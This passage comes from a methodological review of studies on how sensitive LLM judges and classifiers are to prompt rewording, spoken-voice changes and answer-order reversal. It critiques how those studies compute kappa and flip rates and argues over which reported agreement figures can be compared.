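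Elsewhere they give averages of 0.21 for yes/no tasks and 0.28 for graded ones, so the 0.24 probably comes from the same calculation as those two. That calculation may have pooled scores across models as well as prompts, which would lower agreement. The 0.40 is better supported because readers can check it against the table. It is still a large fall, to about the level of agreement between unchanged prompts at a temperature of 0.7.

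Some of the fall may reflect real differences in meaning. Human annotators rated pairs of wordings on how far they requested the same evaluation, and the average score was 76 out of 100. One prompt uses the word "understandable" where another uses "clear and easy to comprehend". A response can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, and Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that the longer wording may subtly raise the standard.

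The researchers had ten annotators score 650 items using the same set of prompts, with at least three annotators per item, to find out how much the wording affects people. The average Cohen's κ was 0.71, Fleiss' kappa was 0.80 and Krippendorff's α was 0.63. The gap between the last two is odd, because they are nearly equal when computed on the same unordered labels. The researchers put all the agreement scores on a scale from 0 to 1. If they did this by mapping −1 to 0 and keeping 1 at 1, Fleiss' kappa on its usual scale would be 0.60.

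Even 0.60 is well above the models' 0.40. The human figure also includes disagreement between people, whereas each model was compared only with itself. The human study therefore supports the claim that the models were unusually sensitive to wording, although the size of the gap is uncertain.

### Yes/no and graded scores

Subasic and colleagues found that yes/no tasks had higher raw agreement than graded ones, 0.32 compared with 0.14, but a lower Fleiss' kappa. Their raw agreement must be the share of items on which all the scores were identical. It can't be the share of matching pairs, because at least four of the ten pairs among five yes/no answers always match, which would put agreement at 0.40 or higher. Five runs answering at random would all agree on about 6% of yes/no items, but on only 0.16% of items graded on a five-point scale.

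The higher raw agreement therefore isn't evidence of greater stability, and the lower Fleiss' kappa doesn't show that yes/no questions make models less stable. All the yes/no tasks in the table were about the quality of a dialogue, such as whether a response was interesting, while the graded tasks included checking an answer against a reference. Kappa for the graded tasks ranges from 0.28 for overall quality on a ten-point scale to 0.69 for whether evidence supports an answer. The subject of the question may matter more than the number of possible scores.

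The paper recommends using a single prompt for yes/no tasks because the original prompt's answer matched the majority of the five in 94.7% of cases. That figure is inflated because the original prompt is one of the five votes. It would match the majority 69% of the time if all five answers were coin tosses, and 90% of the time if each answer were random with a 90% chance of "yes". Fleiss' kappa was between 0.2 and 0.4 on these tasks, so relying on one prompt seems risky.

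Subasic and colleagues also tested whether rewording the prompt changed the ranking of four models. When the models checked answers to factual questions from the SQuAD dataset, 43.3% of the rank positions changed between prompts, even though this was one of only two pairings of task and dataset with an average agreement above 0.61. On a set of everyday dialogues, the ranking never changed, although agreement on that type of task was among the lowest. Fewer flips are needed to reorder models that are close in quality.

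### Spoken questions and reversed options

Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Ear of the Listener*, applied the same idea to nine models that accept speech. They turned 400 multiple-choice questions into audio in English, Chinese and Korean, using male and female synthetic voices and several accents. Gold labels were available, so they reported accuracy as well as Fleiss' kappa.

Kappa was about 0.4 to 0.8 when the voice's gender or accent changed. It was usually higher for larger models, and it rose when Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned step by step before answering. It also rose when Gemini transcribed the audio and then answered from the text, probably because the transcript did not include the accent.

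When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, kappa was typically negative, meaning that agreement was below chance. They interpret this as strong sensitivity to the order, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell by less than 7 points in every language and accent. With a male American voice, its accuracy was 82% before the reversal and about 80% after. The model must therefore have chosen the correct option both times on at least about 62% of the questions, which isn't compatible with agreement below chance.

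The likely explanation is that Wei and colleagues compared the letters of the chosen options rather than their content. Reversing the order of four options swaps the content of A with D and of B with C. A model that always chose the same content would therefore change its letter on every question, and its κ would be −0.33 if it used all four letters equally often. A model that always answered "A" would give matching letters on every question, even though it was choosing different content.

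Reversing the options therefore doesn't preserve the labels when the labels are the letters. The researchers could have fixed this without gold labels by converting each letter back to the option it stood for before computing kappa. Some of the sensitivity to order is probably real, since accuracy fell a little, but these negative values can't show how much.

### Which numbers can be compared

The table lists the main results:

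| Study | What changed | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weber and colleagues** | One choice in the prompt | Cohen's κ | 0.75 at most |
| **Barrie and colleagues** | Nothing | Krippendorff's α | Above 0.8 for most tasks |
| **Liu** | Wording, question sorting | Raw agreement | 0.71 on average for GPT-4o mini |
| **Subasic and colleagues** | Nothing | Fleiss' kappa | 0.89 |
| **Subasic and colleagues** | Wording | Fleiss' kappa | 0.40 on average |
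| **Cohen and colleagues** | Nothing | Cohen's κ | 0.95 |
| **Cohen and colleagues** | Added guidelines | Flip rate | 8–9% |
| **Wei and colleagues** | Voice or accent | Fleiss' kappa | About 0.4 to 0.8 |

The 0.75, the 0.8 and the 0.71 measure different things. The first is the best result among many prompt changes, the second is for unchanged prompts, and the third includes agreement expected by chance. Although both are values of Fleiss' kappa, the 0.40 for reworded prompts and the 0.4 for accents come from different tasks with different label shares, so they don't show that rewording and accents are equally disruptive.

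Some studies report Cohen's κ after a perturbation but compare the new predictions with something other than the original predictions. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) altered students' answers and appears to have computed κ between the model's grades and reference grades. Replacing words with synonyms lowered this κ the most, while paraphrasing hardly changed it. Individual grades could still have changed under paraphrasing. For example, if a model and the reference both give "pass" and "fail" equally often, and the model is 80% accurate before and after a perturbation, its κ with the reference grades is 0.6 both times. But κ between the model's two sets of grades could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1, depending on how many of its errors are the same.

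Drops in accuracy can't be converted into κ either. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on 500 requests of the kind people make to a voice assistant. Typos lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by 1.3 percentage points, and that of Qwen2-7B-Instruct, the most accurate model on clean text, by nearly nine times as much. These drops give only the minimum share of labels that changed, about 1% for the first model and 11% for the second, because changes from wrong to right can offset changes from right to wrong.

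Comparisons within a study are safer than comparisons between studies, especially when they compare a perturbed run with a repeated run of the same model. For GPT-5.2 on the ModelDB files, adding guidelines roughly doubled the flip rate. In the study by Weng and colleagues, rewording a safety policy hardly raised GPT-5.4-mini's flip rate above its baseline. Prompt Lottery, which tested mostly older models, found a much larger change, a fall from 0.89 to 0.40, but this difference between studies doesn't establish that newer models have largely solved the problem.

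Kappa also depends on the task, even for a single model. When GPT-oss-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, judged whether answers were correct, rewording the prompt left Fleiss' kappa at 0.85, close to the baseline. When it judged whether responses were interesting, kappa was 0.15. The owners of the moderation model therefore can't rely on a kappa that other researchers measured on a different task, even with the same model and kind of perturbation.
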